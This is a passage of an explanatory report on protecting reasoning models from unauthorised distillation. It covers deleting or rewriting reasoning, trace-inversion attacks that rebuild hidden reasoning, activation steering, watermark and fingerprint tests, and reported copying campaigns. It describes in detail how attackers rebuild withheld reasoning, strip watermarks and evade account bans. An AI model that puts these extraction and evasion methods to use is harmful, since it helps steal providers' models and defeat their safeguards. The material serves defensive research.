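A provider can leave the model's probabilities alone and change the reasoning afterwards, by deleting it, summarising it or having another model rewrite it. Rewriting can't protect more than deleting against an attacker who adapts, because the attacker can discard the rewritten reasoning and keep the answer. Deleting isn't a complete defence either, because another model can write plausible new reasoning to go with the answer, especially if it has a summary to work from.

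A provider can edit finished reasoning without changing the model's answer. A decoding rule picks each token before the model has reached its answer, so a bad pick can cause a mistake. Editing is slower, though, because a rewriting model has to generate the whole text again before the user can read it.

### Removing the working

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of changing finished answers. The teacher was Qwen3 14B, and the student was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which could already follow instructions and solve many problems. It trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 questions about mathematics, programming and general topics. The student was passive, and the attacker asked each question only once.

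Three of the defences had another model paraphrase the answer, each allowing more reorganisation than the one before. Three more replaced some answers with wrong ones that the teacher was asked to write. Two cut answers off at a fixed length. The last removed the working and returned only the result, such as "42" for a mathematics problem or code without explanation for a programming task.

The table gives the student's scores on MATH-500 (competition mathematics, in percent), HumanEval+ (Python programming, in percent) and MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10). The last column gives the teacher's mathematics score after the defence has changed its answers.

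| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, code | Student, conversation | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 78 |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 78 |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 75 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 68 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60 |
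| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 13 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68 |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 75 |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that had a large effect, and only on mathematics. The code score rose by four problems out of 164. Jiang suggests that a program contains its own reasoning, so a student can learn the method from the code without any commentary.

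The mathematics result is hard to interpret without the student's score before distillation, and Jiang says only that it was well above 31.4%. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured the same student model at 71.2% on MATH-500, though with a different test set-up. If the student started near that level in Jiang's experiment, training on the teacher's unaltered answers had already made it slightly worse, so there was no benefit for the nine defences to remove. The experiment would still show that training on bare results can harm a student, but an attacker can avoid that harm by not training on them. We could also learn little from the weak effect of paraphrasing about how well it works when the teacher's unaltered answers would improve the student.

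The drop in the teacher's own score, from 78.4% to 12.6%, is also puzzling, because deleting the working from a finished answer should leave the result intact. The deletion probably lost or garbled many results too, in which case the student was learning partly from broken answers. A provider that removed the working without damaging the results might see a smaller effect on both models.

Commercial services withhold less than this. They hide the long reasoning trace but return an answer that often includes a short worked solution. Zhang and colleagues tested this milder form of withholding on R1, DeepSeek's open reasoning model. Training on R1's answers alone lowered the same student's score from 71.2% to 61.0%, a much smaller drop than in Jiang's test.

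### Rebuilding the reasoning

Trace inversion, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, generates a substitute for the hidden reasoning. The attacker collects complete reasoning from a weaker open model and has another model summarise it. The attacker then trains a third model to produce full reasoning from a question, an answer and a summary. Finally, the attacker runs this third model on the protected model's answers and summaries, and trains the student on the resulting reasoning.

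The substitute only has to lead sensibly from the question to the answer, without matching the hidden reasoning. Writing it is easier than solving the problem because the inverting model is given the answer. In the tests on R1, the rebuilt traces averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 6,100 for the real ones, and shared about half their tokens with them.

R1 displays its reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues could test the attack on it by comparing students trained on real traces with students trained on rebuilt ones. The weaker open model had 1.5 billion parameters and was distilled from R1. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent. JEEBench contains problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

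| Training text | Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 7B, JEEBench | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| R1's answers with summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| The weaker model's reasoning | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Rebuilt from answers | 66.4 | 29.7 | 44.8 | 16.3 |
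| Rebuilt from answers and summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
| R1's full reasoning | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Full reasoning raised the Qwen student's MATH-500 score by only one point, so there was little for rebuilt reasoning to recover, although the recovery looks nearly perfect. On JEEBench, full reasoning raised Qwen's score by 15.4 points and rebuilt reasoning raised it by 8.0, about half as much. Rebuilt reasoning also gave Llama about half the gain of full reasoning on MATH-500, but on JEEBench Llama did equally well with either.

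When the inverting model had only the answers, without summaries, Qwen gained 1.4 points on JEEBench and Llama gained nothing, so a provider that returned no summary would have denied this attacker most of the benefit. But when the inverting model was trained on R1's own reasoning, Qwen reached 33.2% on JEEBench without summaries. Withholding summaries therefore protects less when the attacker has good reasoning to train the inverting model on.

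Coding didn't fit the pattern. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Llama's score fell from 13.1% to 8.8% after training on rebuilt traces, and training on R1's full reasoning lowered it almost as much. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the mathematical style of the traces doesn't suit programming, and that the student models had trouble with the required answer format.

They also attacked GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that shows only summaries of its reasoning. Collecting 10,000 answers cost $173. Training Qwen directly on the answers and summaries lowered its JEEBench score to 1.6%. They then used an inverting model, trained on R1's reasoning, to rebuild reasoning traces from the same material. Training on the rebuilt traces brought Qwen to 43.7%, but so did training on R1's freely available reasoning. Llama did worse with the rebuilt traces than with R1's. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks,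 R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so an attacker would have little reason to attack the paid model.

The test with the weaker open model is more relevant to a rival that wants to copy a model far ahead of anything it can download. In that test, training raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 31.6%. The gain is small, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with the gain from training on GPT-5.4 mini's actual reasoning. More data might increase Qwen's gain, since with the stronger inverting model, its MATH-500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000.

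### Summaries and later training

Javaheri and colleagues found that rebuilt reasoning comes closer to the real reasoning if the attacker adds reinforcement learning afterwards. Their attack is also simpler, because the model that expands the summaries needs no special training. In the first test, the teacher was an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was Llama 3.2 3B. An instruction-following version of the same Llama model expanded the summaries.

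After distillation alone, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than the one trained on full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the two students performed essentially the same on the two harder mathematics tests, and both did better than one that had skipped distillation. Javaheri and colleagues focused on the harder tests because real distillers probably target problems that the teacher solves much better than the student. On the easier GSM8K problems, training on expanded summaries sometimes caused more forgetting than training on full reasoning.

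They repeated the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the first two, they also trained students on hidden reasoning that they had extracted directly, by a method they disclosed to the providers. After reinforcement learning, these students and those trained through the attack again performed similarly. The comparison did not cover Gemini, so the claim that its summaries give away as much as its hidden reasoning is an extrapolation.

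These students may have been too small to benefit from everything in the full traces. If a 3-billion-parameter model can learn only the main steps of a solution, a summary that lists those steps is enough, but a much larger student might also learn from the details the summary leaves out. Javaheri and colleagues couldn't run reinforcement learning on larger models, and all their tests were in mathematics.

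The results also show that rewriting has limits. Zhang and colleagues point out that their attack uses correct answers and ignores the displayed reasoning, so it works however a provider has corrupted that reasoning. Rewriting can still hinder attackers who don't notice it or don't try to rebuild the reasoning, and unlike deletion, it leaves honest users something to read.

### Rewriting reasoning so that it teaches badly

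Paraphrasing an answer hardly affected the student in Jiang's test, but rewriting it specifically to make it less useful for training can have a much larger effect. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rewrite the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter teacher. They instructed it to keep the answer correct and the text coherent while making the reasoning worse training material.

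Ma and colleagues then improved the instructions automatically. A language model proposed new versions, and the researchers scored each one by training proxy students on the rewritten text and measuring how much accuracy the students lost. The model used these scores to propose better versions. This method needs proxy students only while the provider prepares the instructions, whereas antidistillation sampling runs a proxy for every token.

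With the best instructions, students scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and their accuracy fell by up to 61.3% compared with training on the original reasoning. More capable students lost more accuracy. In the same tests, antidistillation sampling and DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer, lowered the students' accuracy less and the teacher's more.

Ma and colleagues also tried changing the text with gradients, leaving the final answer untouched. This method shifts the numbers that represent each token in the direction that raises a proxy student's loss, then substitutes the nearest real token. All the gradient versions worked less well than written instructions, perhaps because a language model can damage an argument in ways that swapping single tokens can't.

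Rewriting also raised the teacher's accuracy, by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected the teacher's mistakes. A frontier provider shouldn't expect the same benefit. The rewriter had about 17 times as many parameters as the teacher, while a frontier provider would usually use a weaker, cheaper model to edit its best one. A weaker rewriter might add mistakes or fail to follow the reasoning, so we can't tell from Ma and colleagues' figures how rewriting would affect a strong teacher's accuracy.

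They tested only two adaptive attacks, both mild. In one, the attacker paraphrased the traces with Parrot, a small program that rewords sentences. In the other, the attacker gave more weight in training to the steps that seemed most informative. Both attacks made the student worse, the first apparently by further breaking up the structure of the reasoning.

A competent rival would attack differently from either of these, and could ask a strong language model to turn the rewritten reasoning back into a clear argument. The rival could even use gpt-oss-120b, since OpenAI has published its weights. If the provider's rewriting keeps all the facts and calculations, a model of similar ability should be able to put them back in order. Removing some of them makes the argument harder to restore, but also withholds them from the reader.

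### Deleting the turning points

Hartman and colleagues wanted a defence that attackers wouldn't notice. Their method, TraceGuard, deletes some of the sentences that open with words such as "Wait", "Alright" or "Hmm". These words often mark a change of plan or a doubt about an earlier step. Research on "thought anchors" has found that such sentences influence the final answer more than routine calculations do.

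TraceGuard doesn't need a proxy student, and it leaves the teacher's accuracy unchanged because it makes the deletions after the teacher has answered. The next table gives the students' accuracy in percent after training on traces from a 7-billion-parameter teacher.

| Most sentences deleted per trace | Share of MATH text deleted | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | Gemma 3 1B, MATH | Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU |
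|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20.9 | 20.1 | 49.2 | 37.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 18.2 | 18.2 | 49.1 | 36.2 |
| 20 | 17.5% | 16.9 | 16.6 | 45.3 | 33.2 |
| 50 | 35% | 15.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 | 31.7 |

The losses are modest unless the method deletes a lot of text, and removing a third of the reasoning is not a sparse change. But the choice of sentences matters, since deleting the same amount of text at random had much less effect on the student.

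Deleting these sentences does harm, probably because TraceGuard removes "Wait, I made a mistake" but leaves the mistake. The student then trains on a wrong step followed by an unexplained jump to a different method. Rebuilt reasoning without false starts contains neither the mistake nor the correction, and Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes taught students better than R1's original.

TraceGuard kept the teacher more accurate than antidistillation sampling did. With TraceGuard at its strongest setting, the Llama student scored 15.8% on MATH while the teacher stayed at 66.9%. Antidistillation sampling brought the same student to 15.5%, but lowered the teacher to 53.7%. Hartman and colleagues also had a language model rate how natural 32 traces looked, from 1 to 10, with each defence at its mildest tested setting. Unaltered traces averaged 9.6, TraceGuard's 7.3 and antidistillation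 sampling's 3.1. TraceGuard's traces rated higher than antidistillation sampling's partly because its mildest setting was weaker, and so also harmed the student less.

Hartman and colleagues claim that detectability grows in proportion to the number of deleted tokens. What they prove is an upper bound:

KL(P‖Q) ≤ k × m × ln(1/γ)

Here P is the distribution of normal text and Q is the distribution after deleting k tokens. The proof assumes that each token depends only on the m tokens before it and that every possible next token has a probability of at least γ. The divergence can't exceed this line, but it could be far below it and grow in a different pattern. The proof covers random deletions of single tokens, but TraceGuard deletes whole sentences that it selects by their first words.

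For a real language model, the bound is too loose to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, γ is at most one in 100,000, so ln(1/γ) is at least 11.5. TraceGuard's mildest setting removed an average of 162 tokens from each MATH trace. If each token depends on the previous 1,000, the bound is about 1.9 million nats, but a divergence of even a few nats would make altered text easy to recognise.

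An attacker could probably detect TraceGuard by counting how often words like "Wait" and "Hmm" appear. Reasoning models write them often, so thousands of traces that rarely contain either would stand out. Hartman and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could repair the traces. Deleting repetition or odd characters works against antidistillation sampling, but it wouldn't restore missing sentences. A language model might be able to find the gaps and fill them in.

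### Making the model reason in an unhelpful style

A provider can get an effect like rewriting, without running a second model, by changing the teacher's internal activations. Ngo and Chattopadhyay had Gemma 3 12B answer 200 problems normally and again in each of four awkward styles. They averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted the normal average from the styled one. Adding a small multiple of this difference at two layers pushes new answers towards that style.

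One of the four styles uses jargon, another adds a digression on an unrelated topic, a third includes a false start, and the fourth is an informal monologue without backtracking. The provider chooses the style using a secret key and details of the request, so repeated queries don't reveal one fixed pattern. It applies the change only to users it suspects of distillation.

An even mix of the styles lowered MATH-500 accuracy by about 6% to 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and by about 10% to 12% for two other students. The effects of single styles varied more. Starting with an unrelated topic lowered Qwen2.5 3B's GSM8K accuracy by up to 32%, even though the teacher was more accurate in this style than in the other three. Llama responded differently from the other students, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell most with the informal monologue. A provider that doesn't know which model is the student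 therefore can't be sure which style to use. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice tests.

Changing the teacher's activations takes less computation than rewriting its reasoning. In a benchmark of 20 problems, the altered teacher took 18% longer in total, partly because its answers were longer. Users also can't easily switch the style off. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's tests, a user's request for plain English cancelled the jargon when it came from hidden instructions, but not when it came from changed activations.

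Stronger changes caused mistakes. For example, a babysitter on $12 an hour earns $10 in 50 minutes, but a strongly altered answer rounded the time to 0.83 hours and gave $9.96.

The paraphraser DIPPER couldn't undo the defence, but a 14-billion-parameter model could by cleaning up the text. The cleaned traces in the three wordier styles were better training material than the cleaned monologues, apparently because they contained more detail. Ma and colleagues' rewriting may also fail against a capable language model, even if it withstands Parrot, which is a weaker paraphraser than DIPPER.

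### What providers have deployed

Javaheri and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all return summaries instead of their models' full reasoning. Of the three models' summaries they compared, Claude's were the shortest and GPT-5 mini's the longest. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning is typically about four times as long as its summary. Whether or not they stop distillation, summaries can also keep passwords and other secrets in the reasoning from reaching the user.

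By removing prefill, Anthropic took away a different tool, which let attackers choose an answer's first words. Neither measure stops anyone from collecting ordinary answers in bulk. Javaheri and colleagues argue that no change to single answers can stop this without hurting customers. A mathematician who asks for a proof and a rival who wants training data may send the same request, so leaving out steps would harm both.

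They consider it more promising to look for patterns across many requests, which can reveal a campaign even when each request looks innocent. But the requests are hard to link. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 each, and a busy programmer could send that many. A per-account limit would have to be very strict to catch such a campaign.

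VentureBeat reports that Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts across several access routes, and that Anthropic identified the company by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. According to Anthropic, Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, which summaries are meant to protect.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report evaluates distillation defences too, though Javaheri and colleagues point out that it doesn't test the student after reinforcement learning.

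### The scale of reported campaigns, and what stopped them

Google has described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. That is ten times the number Zhang and colleagues used for their main test on GPT-5.4 mini. MiniMax's campaign against Claude involved more than 13 million exchanges. At the price Zhang and colleagues paid per query, that many would cost about $225,000, though a larger model would cost more. Even then, price alone would not deter a company that trains frontier models.

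Three US agencies described a still broader effort in their joint advisory of September 2026. According to MeriTalk's summary, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling this the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

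These accounts come from the companies that say they were attacked and from their government. DeepSeek disputed earlier accusations. TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories Anthropic accused in February had yet responded publicly. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved any rival's model.

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. This let Anthropic watch the campaign develop, but MiniMax had already collected a great deal of data. Banning accounts has slowed other campaigns without ending them, because resellers replace the banned accounts.

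The clearest reported success came from refusing a whole category of requests. Javaheri and colleagues cite a case in Anthropic's September 2026 report in which a rival developer wanted to use Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking skills. Safeguards that keep the model from answering cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped the attempt. MiniMax, by contrast, sought coding and tool use, which a provider can't refuse to everyone without losing much of its business.

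## Can marked probabilities reveal unauthorised copying?

A provider that marks its model's outputs can often show that a rival trained a model on them, if they made up much of the training data. A rival who knows about the mark can often remove it, though some removal methods make the rival's model worse.

### Marking text and counting the marks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in text that readers don't notice but the provider can detect with a secret key. In the best-known design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software uses the key and the last few tokens at each step to select part of the vocabulary, often half, as favoured tokens. The selection looks random to anyone without the key. The provider then tilts the probabilities towards the favoured tokens by adding a fixed amount, δ, to each one's logit.

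If the favoured tokens have a combined probability of 0.5, a δ of 2 raises it to 0.88. But if the model gives an unfavoured token a probability of 0.99, the same δ raises the favoured tokens' combined probability only from 0.01 to 0.07. Text that leaves the model few choices, such as a calculation, therefore carries a weaker mark than an essay.

To look for the mark, the provider uses the key to reconstruct the favoured list at each position and counts how many favoured tokens appear. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, give the usual test:

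z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here G is the number of favoured tokens in a text of T tokens, and γ is the favoured share of the vocabulary. Suppose γ is 0.5 and 130 of 200 tokens are favoured. Unmarked text would have 100 favoured tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. The probability that unmarked text would have a count at least this high, called the p-value, is less than 1 in 60,000.

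Other designs leave each token's average probability unchanged. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the key gives every token a random-looking number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose "all" has a probability of 0.6 and an R of 0.5, while "the" has 0.4 and 0.8. Their scores are 0.31 and 0.57, so the software picks "the". Over many contexts, it still picks "all" 60% of the time, but the tokens it picks tend to have high values of R, which the provider can check. With a single key, the same prompt would always produce the same answer, so TextSeal switches at random between two keys.

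Google uses such a mark, SynthID-Text, in Gemini. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a version of it worldwide to comply with European transparency rules. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the mark may be unreliable on six older models if the user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k setting. The rules concern labelling machine-written text, but the same mark could help trace distillation.

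### How a student inherits the mark

Training raises the probability of whatever token came next in the data. Suppose a favoured token follows "in the" half the time in ordinary text and 70% of the time in marked text. A student model trained on the marked text will learn to favour the same tokens after "in the", without having the key and without its developer noticing.

The student learns this separately for each context, because the favoured list after "in the" is unrelated to the list after "on a". It learns almost nothing of the mark in contexts that are rare in the training data. Pan and colleagues measured how quickly the inherited mark weakens as the list depends on more preceding tokens. They trained Llama 7B on 200,000 marked question-and-answer pairs and tested its output a million tokens at a time. The table gives the median p-values.

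| Preceding tokens that determine the list | Fixed boost | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

A provider that wants to trace distillation should therefore use a short context. But a shorter context makes the mark easier for outsiders to work out, because the same preferences recur more often.

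### Testing a suspect model

A provider that can't see the suspect model's probabilities has to prompt the model and count favoured tokens in its answers. Suppose the model learned the mark for only a tenth of the contexts that come up, and produces favoured tokens there 70% of the time. Its overall rate of favoured tokens is then 52%, and the provider needs about 11,000 tokens to reach a z-score of 4.2. If the provider counts only tokens in the learned contexts, it needs about 110, which occur in roughly 1,100 tokens of output. The provider can't know exactly which contexts the model learned, but it can guess by listing those that are common in its own marked text.

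If the provider can see the suspect model's probabilities, it can run its own marked text through the model and check at every position whether the predicted token is a favoured one. This way, it doesn't have to wait for the right contexts to appear. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this "reading mode" and was the first to show that these tests work on language models.

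In one experiment, Llama 2 wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, and a student model, the older Llama 1, was trained on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. With access to the student's probabilities, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training text was marked. Without that access, reaching the same p-value took about 10% marked text and some 10,000 queries. The provider didn't need to know which texts the student had trained on. When it did know, 1% was enough with or without access to the probabilities. The mark had little effect on the student's benchmark scores.

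The count has to leave out repetition, because a suspect model that repeats phrases from a marked prompt will appear to carry the mark even if it never trained on marked text. Sander and colleagues excluded contexts that appeared in the prompt and counted each combination of context and token only once. Without these precautions, the text-only test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on marked text.

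### Choosing marks that a student will learn

A fixed boost applies to every favoured token, including ones that make no sense in context. Suppose thousands of implausible favoured tokens have a combined probability of 0.1%, and the sensible next word is unfavoured. A δ of 6 multiplies the implausible tokens' odds by about 400 and raises their combined probability to 29%. These tokens damage the text, and a student model learns little from them because each token appears so rarely.

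*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) adapts antidistillation sampling to choose the boosts better. It favours tokens that would make a proxy student, once trained on them, more likely to produce tokens from the favoured list, whereas the original method favours tokens that would make the proxy worse. The aim is to raise L, the total probability that the proxy gives to the favoured list. As in the original method, the ideal boost for a token is the inner product of two gradients, here those of the token's log probability and of L.

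Computing this for every token would be too slow. Xu and colleagues assume that changing the weights to raise one token's logit leaves the others unchanged, and that all logits are equally easy to move. This is exactly true if training changes only the proxy's final layer, and an approximation otherwise. The boost then becomes

Δ(w) = q(w) × (1 − L) for a favoured token

Δ(w) = −q(w) × L for any other token

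where q(w) is the proxy's probability for the token. The provider multiplies Δ by a control strength λ and adds it to the teacher's log probabilities. Each step takes one run of the proxy.

The table compares the two methods in an invented example, where the teacher and the proxy give the same probabilities.

| Token | Favoured? | Original | Fixed boost, δ = 2 | Δ | Fingerprint, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
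| So | No | 0.60 | 0.17 | −0.240 | 0.17 |
| Thus | Yes | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.180 | 0.70 |
| Hence | Yes | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.054 | 0.11 |
| Fig | Yes | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Both methods raise the favoured tokens' total probability from 0.40 to about 0.83. The fixed boost doubles the probability of the out-of-place "Fig", while the fingerprint leaves it almost unchanged. The fingerprint changes the distribution slightly more, with a KL divergence of 0.41 nats compared with 0.39, because boosting all the favoured tokens equally is the smallest change that achieves a given total. KL divergence doesn't measure whether the extra probability went to sensible words.

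### How often the fingerprint works

The main tests used the same 7-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen proxy and Llama student as the original tests of antidistillation sampling. Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on fingerprinted answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 100 on ordinary answers. In the most realistic version, the provider saw only the student's text and had used a different model as its proxy. The fingerprint identified 55% of the copying students without flagging any trained on ordinary answers, while a fixed boost identified 24% of the copying students.

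No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The method also comes with a theoretical limit on false alarms. If n is the number of contexts and g is the share of favoured tokens, the p-value is at most

exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

The limit is cautious. For 130 favoured tokens out of 200, it gives about one in 8,000.

The marks that achieved these detection rates also made the teacher much less accurate. It answered 67% of the problems correctly with the fingerprint and 66% with the fixed boost. Ma and colleagues measured the same teacher at 89% without a mark, in a somewhat different set-up, so the loss was probably around 20 points. Few providers could accept that for ordinary customers. Xu and colleagues suggest applying the fingerprint only to suspected distillers. A student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and the signal weakens as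 the marked share falls.

The provider also had an advantage it might lack in practice, because the contexts for the test came from new answers to the same questions the student had trained on. A real provider would have to guess the questions. However, the fingerprint gave a better balance between detection and quality than a fixed boost in dialogue and programming as well as mathematics, and it kept its lead under four other ways of training the student.

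### Planting a phrase instead

Ma and colleagues, whose rewriting method can make reasoning harder to learn from, also used rewriting to mark it. They had a language model hide a meaningless statement, "x137 = 666", in 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces. To test a model suspected of copying, the provider enters "x137 =" and checks whether the model continues with "666". Training on the marked traces changes the student's probabilities, though the provider never alters the teacher's.

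With five queries, this identified Llama 3.1 8B in every trial, Qwen2.5 1.5B in 98% and Llama 3.2 3B in 55%. With 20 queries, it identified each model in at least 99% of trials. False alarms occurred only with Llama 3.1 8B, in 2% of the 20-query trials. The teacher's accuracy rose slightly, to 91%, probably because the rewriting model corrected some mistakes.

In the same comparison, a fixed boost never identified either Llama model. Statistical marks need thousands of tokens, more than 20 short answers contain, so this result is only weak evidence against them. But it does show that a planted phrase is much easier to check for, especially when a provider can send a rival's service only a few queries.

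The phrase survived three attempts to remove it, including paraphrasing with Parrot and deleting the text around every equals sign. All three also made the student worse at mathematics. But Ma and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know what the phrase looked like, and a meaningless statement that recurs in a tenth of the traces is easy to find by searching for repeated text.

### Removing the mark before or after training

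Statistical marks are more vulnerable to paraphrasing, because the favoured tokens depend on the exact words before them. Pan and colleagues used the program DIPPER to reword the training data. With a fixed boost and a list of favoured tokens that depended on one preceding token, the p-value for 30,000 tokens of the student's text rose from about 10⁻⁷⁸ to 10⁻⁷, so the mark was weaker but still unmistakable. When the list depended on two preceding tokens, the mark disappeared.

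Two other removal methods first estimate which tokens the mark favours and then counteract those preferences. One does this while rewording the training data, and the other while the finished student model generates text. Both removed the detectable mark in every setting tested, and neither required the secret key.

On the conversation test MT-Bench, ordinary paraphrasing lowered the student's score by 15% to 32%, and targeted paraphrasing by 26% to 51%, though a better rewriter than DIPPER might do less damage. Correcting the student's output lowered the score by less than 5%. But correction leaves the mark in the student's weights, so it works only while the attacker controls decoding. If the attacker publishes the weights, the provider can run the model without the correction.

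A mark that doesn't depend on exact wording might survive rewriting better. *Asking Back* (2026) describes using habits in how a model interacts with its users as marks. Students from the Gemma family showed the habit 89% as often as the teacher, while those from the Qwen family showed it only 45% as often. The tests reworded the prompts but not the teacher's responses, so they don't show whether the habits would survive an attacker's rewriting.

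### Mixing and further training

Attackers who collect text from several providers may weaken a mark without trying to. In an extreme case, Pan and colleagues gave two teachers opposite favoured lists, and the marks cancelled out in the student. When one teacher used a fixed boost and the other used SynthID-Text, both marks were much weaker but still detectable. Adding teachers with unrelated keys, while keeping the total amount of data constant, made detection steadily harder, and the student's performance stayed about the same. Such mixtures are realistic because the companies named in the American agencies' advisory took text from several providers.

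Further training on unmarked text also weakens the signal. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student model a second time, on human-written conversations, and the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That is still strong evidence, but they had access to the student model's probabilities.

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a more sensitive test that needs only the suspect model's text. The provider has its own model write answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys never used for customers. The provider then works out how training on each set of answers would change the weights of a small, unmarked model, and does the same for the suspect's answers. After removing the changes that unmarked models' text would also cause, it ranks the keys by how closely their effects match the suspect's. If the suspect never learned from the marked text, the real key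 is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

Chang and colleagues tried this on 1,200 student models from 24 starting models. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test identified 79% of the students when the mark used the shortest of three context lengths and 45% when it used the longest. The earlier text-only test identified 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the mathematics, so their developers had gained little from copying.

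The test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training traces carried the mark. The provider also has to guess which subject the student model was trained on. For students distilled on one collection of mathematics problems, detection was much weaker when the test used GSM8K questions and close to chance when it used general conversation.

The mark remained detectable after distillation was followed by reinforcement learning, but ordinary fine-tuning weakened the signal more. After further fine-tuning on general reasoning, the text-only test identified only 3% of student models at a 5% false-alarm rate, even with the shortest context, while their mathematics scores rose by almost five points. A test that used the weights and the original training traces still identified 92%. A rival can therefore hide the mark from outsiders through ordinary improvements to its model, even though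 the mark remains in the weights.

Marks can also pass to a student model through grades instead of text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a grader slightly prefers answers with secretly chosen features, and a student trained on its judgements acquires the same preferences. Preferences for a way of solving problems survived later fine-tuning better than preferences about the form of an answer. Training aimed at removing the mark weakened it much more than this fine-tuning did, reducing one effect to 1.8 percentage points.

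### What a positive result can prove

A low p-value is evidence that marked text influenced the suspect model, but it doesn't show how the text got into the training data. The developer may have queried the provider through false accounts, bought a dataset without knowing its origin, or hired people who secretly used a chatbot to do their work. Marked text posted online can also end up in training data. This incidental text would usually be too small a share of the data to trigger a text-only test, but tests with access to the weights are more sensitive. *DITTO* (2025) shows that an attacker may also be able to make another model's text carry a provider's mark, so a mark alone is weak evidence of origin.

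The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of models tested. A provider that tests 1,000 innocent models at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% should expect to accuse one of them. It can reduce this risk by testing only models it already suspects and by repeating any positive test with new prompts. To convince a court or regulator, it would also need someone independent to check the result without revealing the key to the accused. Chang and colleagues' procedure allows an authorised third party to run the test.

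Finding the mark in a rival's model is most useful alongside other evidence. Anthropic has linked campaigns to particular companies through account records, which show who requested the text but not how they used it. The mark could be evidence that a company trained its model on the text, supporting a claim that it broke terms forbidding customers to train competing models. Failing to find the mark is much less informative, since it may have been too weak or the rival may have removed it. Libon and colleagues argue that tests of watermarks should include attackers who try to avoid detection, since providers and policymakers may otherwise rely too heavily on the results.

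The prospect of exposure may deter some companies, but a watermark doesn't make the text harder to learn from. By the time a test detects the copying, the rival already has the trained model. The provider can close accounts and seek compensation, but if the rival has published the weights, people who have downloaded them can keep using the model.

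## What does the control cost honest users?

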